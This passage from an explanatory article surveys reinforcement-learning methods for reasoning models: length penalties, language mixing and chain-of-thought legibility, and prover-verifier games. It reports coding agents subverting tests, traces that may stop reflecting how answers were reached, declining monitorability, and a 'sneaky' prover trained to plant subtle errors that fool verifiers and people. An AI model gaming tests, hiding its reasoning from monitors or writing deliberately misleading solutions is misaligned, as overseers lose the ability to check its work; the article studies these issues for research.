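That is good evidence that a loss function can lengthen traces by itself. But it doesn't explain why R1-Zero's traces grew. Under GRPO every advantage is zero when all attempts fail, so any pressure towards length has to come from problems the model solves some of the time. Fatemi and colleagues also trained the model on four unsolvable problems with GRPO, and its outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest that only the KL penalty still had an effect, and that short outputs incur less of it.

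Their remedy is to follow ordinary training on hard problems with a second phase on problems that the model solves at least occasionally, so that rewards for correct answers can train it to stop sooner. They used PPO and only eight MATH problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for giving no boxed answer. The reward doesn't depend on length. The table shows results before and after this phase for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

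| Benchmark | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

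The method preserves or improves accuracy on average, as Fatemi and colleagues say, but the whole gain comes from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and engineering questions. Every mathematics score fell by one to three percentage points. However, the mathematics traces also became 37% to 63% shorter, so a large part of the deleted text must have contributed little to accuracy.

### Designs for a length penalty

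Many developers put length into the reward directly. Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, which came out at the same time as R1, compares each answer with the others in its group. If ℓ is an answer's length, the length term is

λ = 0.5 − (ℓ − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest).

A right answer receives λ, which ranges from +0.5 for the shortest answer in the group to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer receives λ only when λ is negative, so it never gains reward for being short. Here is how this would work for four invented answers, with the length term simply added to the verdict.

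| Answer | Length | Verdict | Length term | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1,000 tokens | right | +0.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 |
| K | 3,000 tokens | right | 0 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| M | 2,000 tokens | wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| N | 5,000 tokens | wrong | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

A verdict reward alone would have given J and K +0.5 each, and M and N −0.5 each. Now training reinforces J twice as strongly as K and discourages N twice as strongly as M.

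Moonshot found that the penalty could slow early training, so it introduced it only later. Its short-answer version of the model, trained with this penalty and a lower maximum output length, scored 60.8% on the 2024 AIME with an average of 3,272 tokens. The full version scored 77.5%.

Other designs apply the length term to right answers only. In *GRPO-LEAD*, Zhang and Zuo (2025) give a right answer a reward of exp(−0.05z), where z is the number of standard deviations by which its length exceeds the average right answer in the group. A right answer one standard deviation longer than average earns 0.95, and one that is one standard deviation shorter earns 1.05. Every wrong answer gets −1. Zhang and Zuo chose −1 instead of 0 to discourage guessing, reasoning that an attempt then has a positive expected reward only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. But GRPO subtracts the group's average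 and divides by its standard deviation, so without the length term, rewards of 1 and −1 would produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. The −1 mainly widens the gap between right and wrong answers, which roughly halves the relative influence of length.

A third option lets the user choose the length. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes L1, a method by Aggarwal and Welleck in which the prompt tells the model how many tokens to think for. In its basic form, the reward is the correctness score minus a small constant times the difference between the target length and the actual length. The same model can then answer quickly or carefully, but someone has to choose the length before knowing how hard the problem is.

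DAPO, the refinement of GRPO that drops the KL penalty, uses a more limited length penalty. It applies only to responses longer than 16,384 tokens, so it would not discourage a 10,000-token answer to a simple sum. Above that threshold, the penalty grows steadily and reaches 1 at 20,480 tokens. It replaces a sudden cut-off with a gradual one to make training more stable, and adding it raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 38% to 41%.

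### When the penalty destroys the reasoning

These results come from different models, so they don't show which design is best. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards on one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, which could already reason at length. Each run used GRPO with 16 attempts per problem. In several runs, responses became very short and accuracy fell sharply, a failure they call reward collapse.

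In the table, ℓ is the number of tokens and L is the maximum. The results are for MATH-500 after 1,200 steps, except those for correctness alone, which are from step 1,000.

| Reward | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Correctness only | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Subtract 0.3ℓ/L from every answer | 68.0% | 561 |
| Add 0.3(1 − ℓ/L) to right answers, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
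| The same, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| GRPO-LEAD | 55.8% | 1,005 |
| ACOER | 88.4% | 2,134 |

Even rewarding correctness alone shortened the traces by 26%. The limit of 8,192 thinking tokens during training may have contributed. Attempts cut off at the limit were unlikely to earn a reward, so it acted as a length penalty.

Lee and colleagues blame the collapses mainly on penalising wrong answers for their length. If two attempts at a problem both fail, one with 900 tokens and the other with 1,000, a verdict reward gives both an advantage of zero. A penalty of just 0.00001 per token changes the rewards to −0.009 and −0.010, each 0.0005 from their average. The standard deviation is also 0.0005, so dividing by it gives advantages of +1 and −1.

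The two attempts would have had the same advantages if the 900-token answer had been right. Training reinforces a wrong answer at full strength merely because it is shorter, and a model can always write a shorter wrong answer by thinking less. A smaller penalty doesn't help, because the division cancels its size. The same division made Ke and colleagues' tiny penalty on large edits strong, but they penalised only correct repairs.

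The advantage stays bounded as the two lengths converge, although Lee and colleagues say it grows without limit. Under their formula, the advantages for two answers are always +1 and −1, and none can reach 4 in a group of 16. But a steady push in the wrong direction could still cause a collapse over hundreds of steps.

To test their explanation, they took the bonus for short right answers and added a length term for wrong ones, with weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. All three runs collapsed, to between 62% and 66% accuracy. This looks like strong evidence, but there are several problems with it. As printed, the formula penalises short wrong answers the most, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires. (Some developers do this deliberately. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* describes a system called Autothink whose reward rises with the length of wrong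 answers.)

One of the two runs without any length term for wrong answers also collapsed, following almost the same course as the run with a weight of 0.01. The two averaged 1,634 and 1,598 tokens after 600 steps, and 970 and 1,005 after 800. The bonus for short right answers may have caused much of the damage in all of these runs. Lee and colleagues recognise that the bonus can cause such damage, because the division also magnifies small differences in length when every attempt is right.

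GRPO-LEAD's collapse is also hard to attribute to wrong answers, because in Zhang and Zuo's version a wrong answer gets −1 whatever its length. Zhang and Zuo may have avoided the collapse by stopping early. They trained their 7-billion-parameter models for about 200 steps and kept the best versions, and in Lee and colleagues' comparison GRPO-LEAD still scored 88.8% at step 200.

*LEAD* (2026), a different method from GRPO-LEAD, makes a broader criticism of adding a length reward with a fixed weight before dividing by the standard deviation. This makes the effective strength of the length term change from group to group. If half of a group's answers are right, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so a difference of 0.01 in the length term changes the advantage by only 0.02. In a group of two right answers, the same difference puts the advantages 2 apart, at +1 and −1.

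Lee and colleagues' own method, ACOER, gives a bonus for brevity only to right answers. It measures each answer against a budget equal to 85% of the recent average length of right answers, so the budget shrinks as right answers get shorter. The weight of the bonus starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% per step, unless accuracy has fallen by two percentage points or more over the last 100 steps, in which case the weight shrinks by 5% per step.

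With this reward, the model used 62% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and lost only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. The main weakness is the small number of runs. The fixed bonus looked stable in one run and collapsed in another, so showing that ACOER reliably prevents collapse would take several runs. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few and that larger models may behave differently.

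### Lost accuracy on hard problems

A length penalty can also reduce accuracy without a visible collapse. In the more successful run with the fixed bonus, accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 84.4% on MATH-500, but from 55.3% to 33.2% on the harder problems of OlympiadBench.

Hard problems need more tokens. In a set of 3,000 problems with eight attempts each, *The Halt Vector* (2026) found that correct answers averaged about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones. Difficulty alone may therefore explain why correct responses tend to be shorter than incorrect ones across a whole benchmark, a pattern that Fatemi and colleagues, among others, use to argue for brevity.

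Suppose a model solves a hard problem 10% of the time with 1,000 tokens and 30% of the time with 7,000, and that L is 8,192. The table gives the average reward for each approach.

| Reward | 1,000 tokens | 7,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Subtract 0.3ℓ/L from every answer | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Add 0.3(1 − ℓ/L) to right answers | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The penalty on every answer makes it better to give up early, because the model is penalized for 7,000 tokens each time but succeeds less than a third of the time. The bonus avoids this because the model receives it only when it succeeds. The bonus still hurt accuracy on OlympiadBench, possibly because of easy problems. These often produce groups in which every answer is right and only length affects the reward, so the model learns to stop early. That habit can carry over to problems where it needs to keep going.

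An obvious solution is to set a separate length limit for each problem. *The Halt Vector* tested this on its stored attempts, without training a model. A single token limit for all problems left about 52% of them without a useful training signal. Setting each problem's limit at the 30th percentile of the lengths of its correct answers reduced that to about 1%. In a training run, an ordinary length penalty applied equally to all problems shortened thinking by only 5.9% and lowered accuracy on AMC problems from 81.3% to 80.3%.

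*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Adaptive Length Penalty, which estimates a problem's difficulty from the share of sampled attempts that succeed. The method penalises length heavily on problems the model usually solves and lightly on those it usually fails.

ACOER has no explicit measure of difficulty, but it still shortened responses to easy problems by a larger proportion than responses to hard ones. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the average response fell from 2,814 tokens to 603, and accuracy stayed at 97.7%. On the hardest, the average fell from 8,404 tokens to 3,986, and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. That drop is about five problems out of 134, so it could be due to chance. On MATH-Hard, a separate set of 1,324 difficult problems, accuracy rose from 76.4% before training to 78.1% after.

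Even a length penalty with a well-chosen standard for each problem applies to the whole trace. *APR* (2026) argues that such penalties can't distinguish redundant passages from necessary ones and so risk removing steps the model needs. Several newer methods try to penalise only the redundant parts. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* identifies whether a passage works out constraints, calculates or revises the approach, and bases the penalty on that role and on how repetitive the passage is.

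*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) shows that penalizing redundant tokens and rewarding informative ones can help but doesn't remove the trade-off between length and accuracy. Ordinary GRPO averaged 42.3% on four mathematics benchmarks with 4,461 tokens. A penalty on redundant tokens reduced the length to 2,291 tokens, and a stronger penalty reduced it to 1,806. Both versions scored only about 36%, so the paper's claim that strengthening the penalty did not harm correctness is true only of the change from the first penalty to the second. Increasing the reward for informative tokens raised accuracy to 39.9% with 2,179 tokens, which is 2.4 percentage points below ordinary GRPO at about half the length.

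## Reasoning that mixes languages or stops making sense to readers

Controlling the length of a trace doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning, because even a short trace can be baffling. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose fivefold during training, but its traces were hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese partway through. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the base model, which had learned mostly from text in those two languages. To take an invented example, a mixed trace might include the step "so the dog is 至少 third", where 至少 means "at least". A bilingual reader could follow this easily but many users could not, and R1-Zero earned the same reward whether or not they could.

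Developers also have a practical reason to want readable traces. OpenAI found that a second model with access to a coding agent's reasoning, actions and final output was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. A test suite can't reveal this kind of specification gaming, because the agent's code passes.

### A reward for staying in one language

When DeepSeek trained R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, it added a reward for language consistency:

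language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace.

A ten-word trace with seven words in the target language scores 7/10 = 0.7. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward. The table shows how it would affect four invented attempts at one problem, each with a ten-word trace.

| Attempt | Verdict | Words in target language | Reward | Reward minus group average |
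|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | right | 10 | 2.0 | +0.65 |
| Q | right | 7 | 1.7 | +0.35 |
| S | wrong | 10 | 1.0 | −0.35 |
| T | wrong | 7 | 0.7 | −0.65 |

A verdict reward alone would have given P and Q +0.5 each. With the language reward, training reinforces P almost twice as strongly as Q. A right answer can never score below a wrong one, because a right answer with no words in the target language still earns 1.0, the most that a wrong answer can get. But when the attempts in a group are all right or all wrong, language alone determines the advantages, as length did under some length penalties. This is probably less harmful with language than with length, since a model can switch to English without reasoning less.

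DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the same readable examples as R1. The reward kept language consistency stable during training, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more. With the reward, accuracy was about the same on a mathematics benchmark and slightly lower on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek accepted that loss because people preferred the more readable output. The experiment covered only one model, about a hundredth the size of R1, so the effect on accuracy could be different for larger models.

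The reward also measures something much narrower than legibility. In a discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter quoted a fragment from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model: "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". All five words are English, so the fragment would earn the full reward of 1.0.

### Readable examples before reinforcement learning

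DeepSeek applied its other remedy before R1's reinforcement learning began. It sampled several traces per problem from R1-Zero and kept those with right answers and a readable format. People rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote many more to match, and people checked the results. To remove mixed languages, DeepSeek had another of its models translate each trace into the language of the question. DeepSeek then trained the base model to imitate thousands of these examples.

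The table shows scores at several stages. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for high-school students, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format.

| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 50.0% | 46.6% |
| R1 after the readable examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 57.5% | 71.7% |
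| R1 after reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 63.5% | 72.0% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 65.9% | 83.3% |

The model in the second row had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so its lower AIME score (59.0%, against 77.9% for R1-Zero) is not necessarily a result of making the traces readable. R1-Zero had scored only 15.6% before reinforcement learning, so imitating the rewritten traces produced about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero got from its whole training run. The rewritten traces evidently kept much of what made the originals useful.

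The finished R1 beat R1-Zero on AIME but remained nine points behind on CNMO. Making R1's output more readable may have lowered its CNMO score, but the gap could also reflect R1-Zero's output limit, which late in training was twice the limit in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek says it made R1's reasoning resemble a person thinking aloud mainly for commercial reasons, since users find that style more engaging. R1 often writes "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided the first person. Because its engineers chose this style, DeepSeek warns that users may trust it more than they should.

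### Ways of grading legibility

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) and similar work show that researchers agree little on what to measure. The paper finds that some ask an AI judge whether a person could follow a trace, while others ask people directly. A strong AI judge may be too generous because it can fill in a missing step that a weaker reader would need.

Arun Jose's *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* (2025) is the best-known study of the problem. ("Chain of thought", or CoT, is another name for a reasoning trace.) According to Sullivan and Koller's *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), its main results were that leading reasoning models sometimes wrote apparently nonsensical passages within otherwise valid traces, and that removing those passages considerably reduced performance. A commenter on *The unintelligibility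 is ours* quotes some of Jose's scores, where higher means less legible. R1-Zero scored 4.59, R1 4.30, Alibaba's QwQ 3.78, and smaller models trained on R1's outputs about 3.3.

If those scores are right, DeepSeek's remedies made little difference to R1. The commenter doubts R1's score because they have used the model often and usually found its traces clear. Another participant examined hundreds of traces from several open models and did not find the kind of nonsense Jose reported.

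Sullivan and Koller measure legibility with a prediction test instead of asking for an opinion on style. They cut each trace off at ten points, from the very beginning to 90% of the way through, and give each fragment to three other models without the original question. These models predict which answer the model that wrote the trace will give, and a trace counts as more legible the more often their predictions match that answer.

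They used this test to compare imitation of worked solutions with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. They trained three small models each way on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and ran each combination five times. In the last column of the table, a negative number means that reinforcement learning produced less legible traces than imitation.

| Model | Solved before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation | Difference in legibility |
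|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

(The first column is generous. The untrained models tended to continue with new questions after answering, and it combines the scores for their first and last answers.)

Llama and Gemma became less legible, but Qwen did not. One Llama trace confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog itself, which was not part of the problem. The results were similar when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with about the same accuracy.

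Sullivan and Koller conclude that a model's language drifts when the task is new to it. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its first answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn new behaviour, and their use of words changed as they learned it. Drift probably doesn't keep increasing with difficulty, however. If a problem is so hard that every attempt fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, and Sullivan and Koller use this to explain why Gemma drifted less than Llama.

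The comparison covers only three models and one set of problems, so other differences between Qwen and the rest could explain the result. The test also favours traces that reveal the answer early. A trace that lays out every step clearly would score badly if the deciding calculation appeared only in its last line.

### Whether the strange text does any work

Jose's removal experiment suggests that unreadable passages help the model reach its answer. But deleting a passage also leaves a gap unlike anything in the model's training, and may remove readable calculations too. The passage may also help only because its tokens allow more computation. Deleting readable passages of the same length, or replacing the unreadable ones with plain translations, would help separate these possibilities.

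In an example from *The unintelligibility is ours*, DeepSeek V3.2's shorthand didn't save tokens, as it should have if the model were inventing a more efficient language. The model's training included both a length penalty and a language reward. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, its traces became terser as they went on, dropping verbs and spaces. It shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", but each abbreviation takes two tokens and each full word takes one. A 92-token passage of this shorthand took only 89 tokens when written out in full.

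The shorthand looks more like an imitation of human notes. In one trace, the model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters sound the same, so a person typing Chinese phonetically could easily choose the wrong one. The model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the mistake from text that people typed.

Strange text can also become more likely without helping the model. GRPO reinforces an odd word that happens to appear in several correct traces, even if it contributed nothing. Sullivan and Koller had the Llama models from different reinforcement-learning runs read one another's traces, and did the same for Gemma. These models understood one another less well than models trained by imitation did, so the runs had apparently drifted in different directions. We would expect this if chance decides which of several equally successful habits takes over, though different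 runs could also have found different useful codes.

Some evidence also suggests that useful but unreadable reasoning is hard to learn. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes an attempt to train a small model to solve mathematics problems with reasoning that people would not recognise as mathematics. Once the developers strengthened the program that judged readability, the model found no reasoning that was both unreadable and helpful, even after about a billion tokens of training, though a much larger model might do better.

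Mixing languages may be partly useful and partly a sign of trouble. The commenters quote a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex by Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group. In the model's traces, 0.55% of tokens were in a non-Latin script, 34 times the share for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, much as they do when bilingual people switch languages mid-sentence, but they were more common when the model was stuck in a repetitive loop.

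### Models that stayed readable

Several participants in the LessWrong discussion say that o3 is an exception, and that traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, Kimi and other families are much closer to ordinary English. If they are right, correctness-only rewards don't inevitably make traces unreadable. On this view, o3's odd vocabulary came from something in OpenAI's training, and later OpenAI models may have inherited it by learning from o3's traces.

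This comparison is hard to interpret because most of the readable models had training that helped keep their traces readable. R1 was trained with readable examples and a language reward. According to the discussion, Anthropic directly supervised its models' traces until Claude 4.5, and later models still learned from traces by earlier ones. Nobody outside Google and xAI knows what they did to the traces of Gemini and Grok. A trace may therefore be readable because the developer worked on it, not because reinforcement learning preserves readability.

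The evidence from o3 is also mixed. A commenter who had helped analyse its traces said that the constant repetition of words such as "disclaim" came mostly from later safety training, in which OpenAI trained on the traces directly. If so, training on the traces made them worse. But OpenAI reported in a March 2026 post that certain words had already changed their meaning during o3's reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training.

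The clearest evidence comes from models whose developers published the training method and did nothing to keep the traces readable. R1-Zero became hard to read, though one participant found it far less strange than o3. Sullivan and Koller's Llama and Gemma models also became less legible, while their Qwen model stayed legible with the same kind of reward. Rewarding only correct answers therefore allows the language to drift, but whether it does depends on the rest of the training setup. The starting model and the difficulty of the task seem to matter a great deal.

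### Arguments over rewarding a readable trace

The obvious argument for rewarding legibility is that drift makes the trace less useful as a record, even if nobody interferes with it. A monitor can't use text it doesn't understand, and Sullivan and Koller's results suggest that even a sibling model trained on the same problems may interpret the text poorly.

The main argument against rewarding how a trace looks is that the trace may stop reflecting the process that produced the answer. A model could learn to write a tidy explanation while something else determines its answer, and a reader would have no obvious reason to suspect this. The risk is probably greater when the reward depends on what the trace reveals than when it depends only on the language or wording. For part of R1's training, DeepSeek based the helpfulness reward only on the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning,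 but based the harmlessness reward on both the summary and the trace.

Even readable traces are an imperfect record of a model's reasoning. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in a trace changed the chance of a correct answer by having the model continue many times from that point. They then trained another model to identify the important steps from the text. This second model improved a lot on traces that led to wrong answers, but remained far from perfect on those that led to right ones. A person may understand every sentence of a correct solution and still misjudge which steps mattered. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) adds that researchers rarely test whether traces are valid, because no program can check ordinary prose the way Lean checks a proof.

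Training a model to imitate good examples is a gentler way to shape its reasoning traces than rewarding them. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), imitation made traces more likely to contain concrete steps and explicit calculations. The language did not stay as varied in settings with extra rewards. But imitation also puts pressure on the trace, and o3's safety training suggests that it can backfire.

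Sullivan and Koller go further and argue that legibility must cost accuracy. They define language drift as the KL divergence of the model from human writing, averaged over what people would write, and prove that for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher expected reward. The theorem is correct, but their definition counts avoiding human mistakes as drift. Suppose that people solve a problem correctly half the time, and that a model copies their solutions but picks a correct one with probability p. Its drift is

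½ ln(0.5/p) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − p)).

This is 0 when p is 0.5, about 0.51 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.99, and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Yet a person could have written every trace, so the theorem doesn't show that a more accurate model must be harder to read. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but maintain that it still counts, because a familiar trace that leads to a different answer has changed its meaning. They haven't yet tested the theorem experimentally. The best direct evidence that keeping reasoning readable hurts performance is still DeepSeek's ablation, which found a small loss in coding and none in mathematics.

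### What the laboratories disclosed in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported accidentally exposing reasoning traces to the reward. One such error at Anthropic affected about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate one had already exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, credits Anthropic for reporting the errors but says they make the traces less trustworthy as evidence of a model's intentions.

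Redwood Research estimates that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain an exposed trace, the chance that such a sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. At 0.01%, the chance is only about 1%, so catching the smaller error would have required a different kind of check.

OpenAI later disclosed its own accidental grading of traces and concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the reviewer would otherwise have had.

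Anthropic has also described the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect or predict a model's behaviour from its trace. Guan, Wang and colleagues had warned in *Monitoring Monitorability* that changes in training methods, data or scale could erode it. Strange wording can lower monitorability, but so can clear prose that leaves out what mattered, and rewarding readable wording would not prevent those omissions.

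## Training solutions to be checkable by a weaker model

A reader can find a solution clear and still miss the mistake in it, so one way to measure legibility is to show people a mix of right and wrong solutions and count how often they judge them correctly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using solutions from a model that had been rewarded only for correct answers. They then tried to make the solutions easier to check by training the model to convince a much weaker one.

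The experiment used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school word problems, which current models nearly always solve, so its accuracy figures are a poor guide to today's systems. But later researchers have built on its method and tried to remove the trade-off it showed.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

Kirchner and colleagues took a model lightly trained on human-written mathematics and trained it further with PPO and a verdict reward. It solved many more problems, but its solutions grew longer, partly because it began to solve each question in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. After about 8,000 steps, they reached the maximum length and accuracy dropped sharply.

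To measure legibility, the team asked 75 people to judge solutions from different stages of training. Each person had 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and had to judge the whole solution, not just its answer. Half the solutions were right and half were wrong, so a person who accepted everything would score 50%. The campaign collected 15,983 judgements, and the team excluded four people who did no better than chance.

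According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people could reliably judge the starting model's solutions, but they became slower and less accurate at judging them as the model's training went on. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions. The decline was worst on questions the model often got wrong, where readers most need to check.

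The 45-second time limit makes this result harder to interpret. A solution that works through a problem three times takes longer to check even if every line is clear, so some of the extra errors may come from length alone. Giving people more time for longer solutions would have helped separate the effect of length from that of unclear writing.

### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

The remedy was a prover-verifier game, which Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. The idea comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it before deciding whether to accept it (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026).

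In the version by Kirchner and colleagues, both players are language models, and the verifier has about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The same prover model plays two roles, depending on its prompt. The helpful role is to write a correct solution that the verifier accepts. The sneaky role is to write a wrong solution that the verifier accepts, and the prompt for this role includes an instruction to add a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

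Each round starts with the verifier learning to predict whether solutions are right. It trains on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the starting prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover, in both of its roles, then trains against this verifier. Its new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models go back to their starting parameters before the next round. The next verifier therefore trains on errors that fooled the last one, so the sneaky prover has to look for different errors.

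The reward depends on how the verifier's score for a solution compares with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. If V is the score minus that average, then

reward = a·V if V is positive, and −1 otherwise.

Here a is +1 if the solution fits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't.

One of OpenAI's sample problems says that Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The right solution makes Shawna 9 and her father 45. In one round, the sneaky prover multiplied by five twice, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Suppose that the verifier gives the right solution a score of 2.0 and the wrong one 1.2, and that the average is 1.0 in both roles. (These scores are invented.)

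| Solution | V | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father is 45 | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Father is 75 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Father is 75, once the verifier recognises the error | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |

Under this rule, convincing the verifier matters more than being right. In the helpful role, a right solution that scores slightly below average gets −1, while a wrong one that scores slightly above average gets a penalty close to zero.

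Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule deliberately. They also tried always giving the lowest reward to a solution that didn't fit its role, but training went worse, probably because helpful and sneaky solutions settled into different styles and a verifier could reject the sneaky ones without checking any mathematics. Under the chosen rule, a very small classifier could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last round.

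### A tax of 20 percentage points

Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as they judged the starting model's. But according to OpenAI, the prover's accuracy had improved only half as much as that of a model trained for correctness alone.

Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two accuracies as 60% with the game and 80% with the correctness-only reward, a tax of 20 percentage points. If the game produced half the improvement that the correctness-only reward did, the starting model must have solved about 40% of the problems.

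Results were similar with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but training became unstable with a ten-thousandth. In one sample, the prover answered the question about Shawna's father with a long passage about defining "useful concepts" and concluded that he paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they say that poorly chosen training settings could also explain the failures with both the smallest and largest verifiers.

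The sneaky prover also improved. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound apart from a single flaw. People became worse at spotting that the solutions were wrong, but the evidence for this is weak because it comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month and may have become tired. If the finding holds, the method produces a model that is good at misleading people, although its solutions could help train other models to find errors.

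The same pilot tested a simpler scheme without roles, in which the prover's reward was just the verifier's score. The verifiers became harder to fool, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly. A verifier that is hard to fool therefore may not be enough to make a prover's text easier for people to check.

### Where the accuracy might go

Kirchner and colleagues think the tax may be so high because the prover has to work out the answer in the same text that the reader checks. If the verifier gives low scores to solutions with false starts, the prover can't try several approaches until it finds one that works.

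The reward rule alone could also reduce accuracy. Suppose a tangled style gives the right answer 80% of the time but always scores below average, while a clear style gives the right answer 60% of the time and always scores 1 above average. In the helpful role, the tangled style gets a reward of −1 every time. The clear style averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, so training favours it despite its lower accuracy. In practice the verifier should give wrong solutions lower scores, which reduces this effect, but a weak verifier will miss some errors.

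Training one model to play both roles may also have hurt the helpful prover. Its accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its parameters with a prover that was learning to give wrong answers.

The comparison may also overstate the tax. Kirchner and colleagues point out that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow. They knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. A fairer comparison would plot people's accuracy against the model's throughout both kinds of training and measure the gap between the two curves.

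There is some evidence that a model can write more informative reasoning without becoming less accurate. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* describes a test of whether a second model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does when it also sees the question. Training only for correctness lowered the score on this test in 17 of 40 tasks. When the researchers added the test to the reward, the score rose and accuracy stayed about the same.

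This is much easier than checking a solution, because the second model doesn't have to find errors. The researchers also chose a strong second model, GPT-4o mini, while the model that wrote the reasoning had only 3 billion parameters. On many of the tasks where the reasoning had scored worst, that smaller model learned to answer about as well without writing any reasoning. If the text isn't helping the model find the answer, rewriting it for a reader doesn't reduce accuracy. A loss of accuracy is most likely on harder problems, where the model needs the text.

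### Separating the solver from the translator

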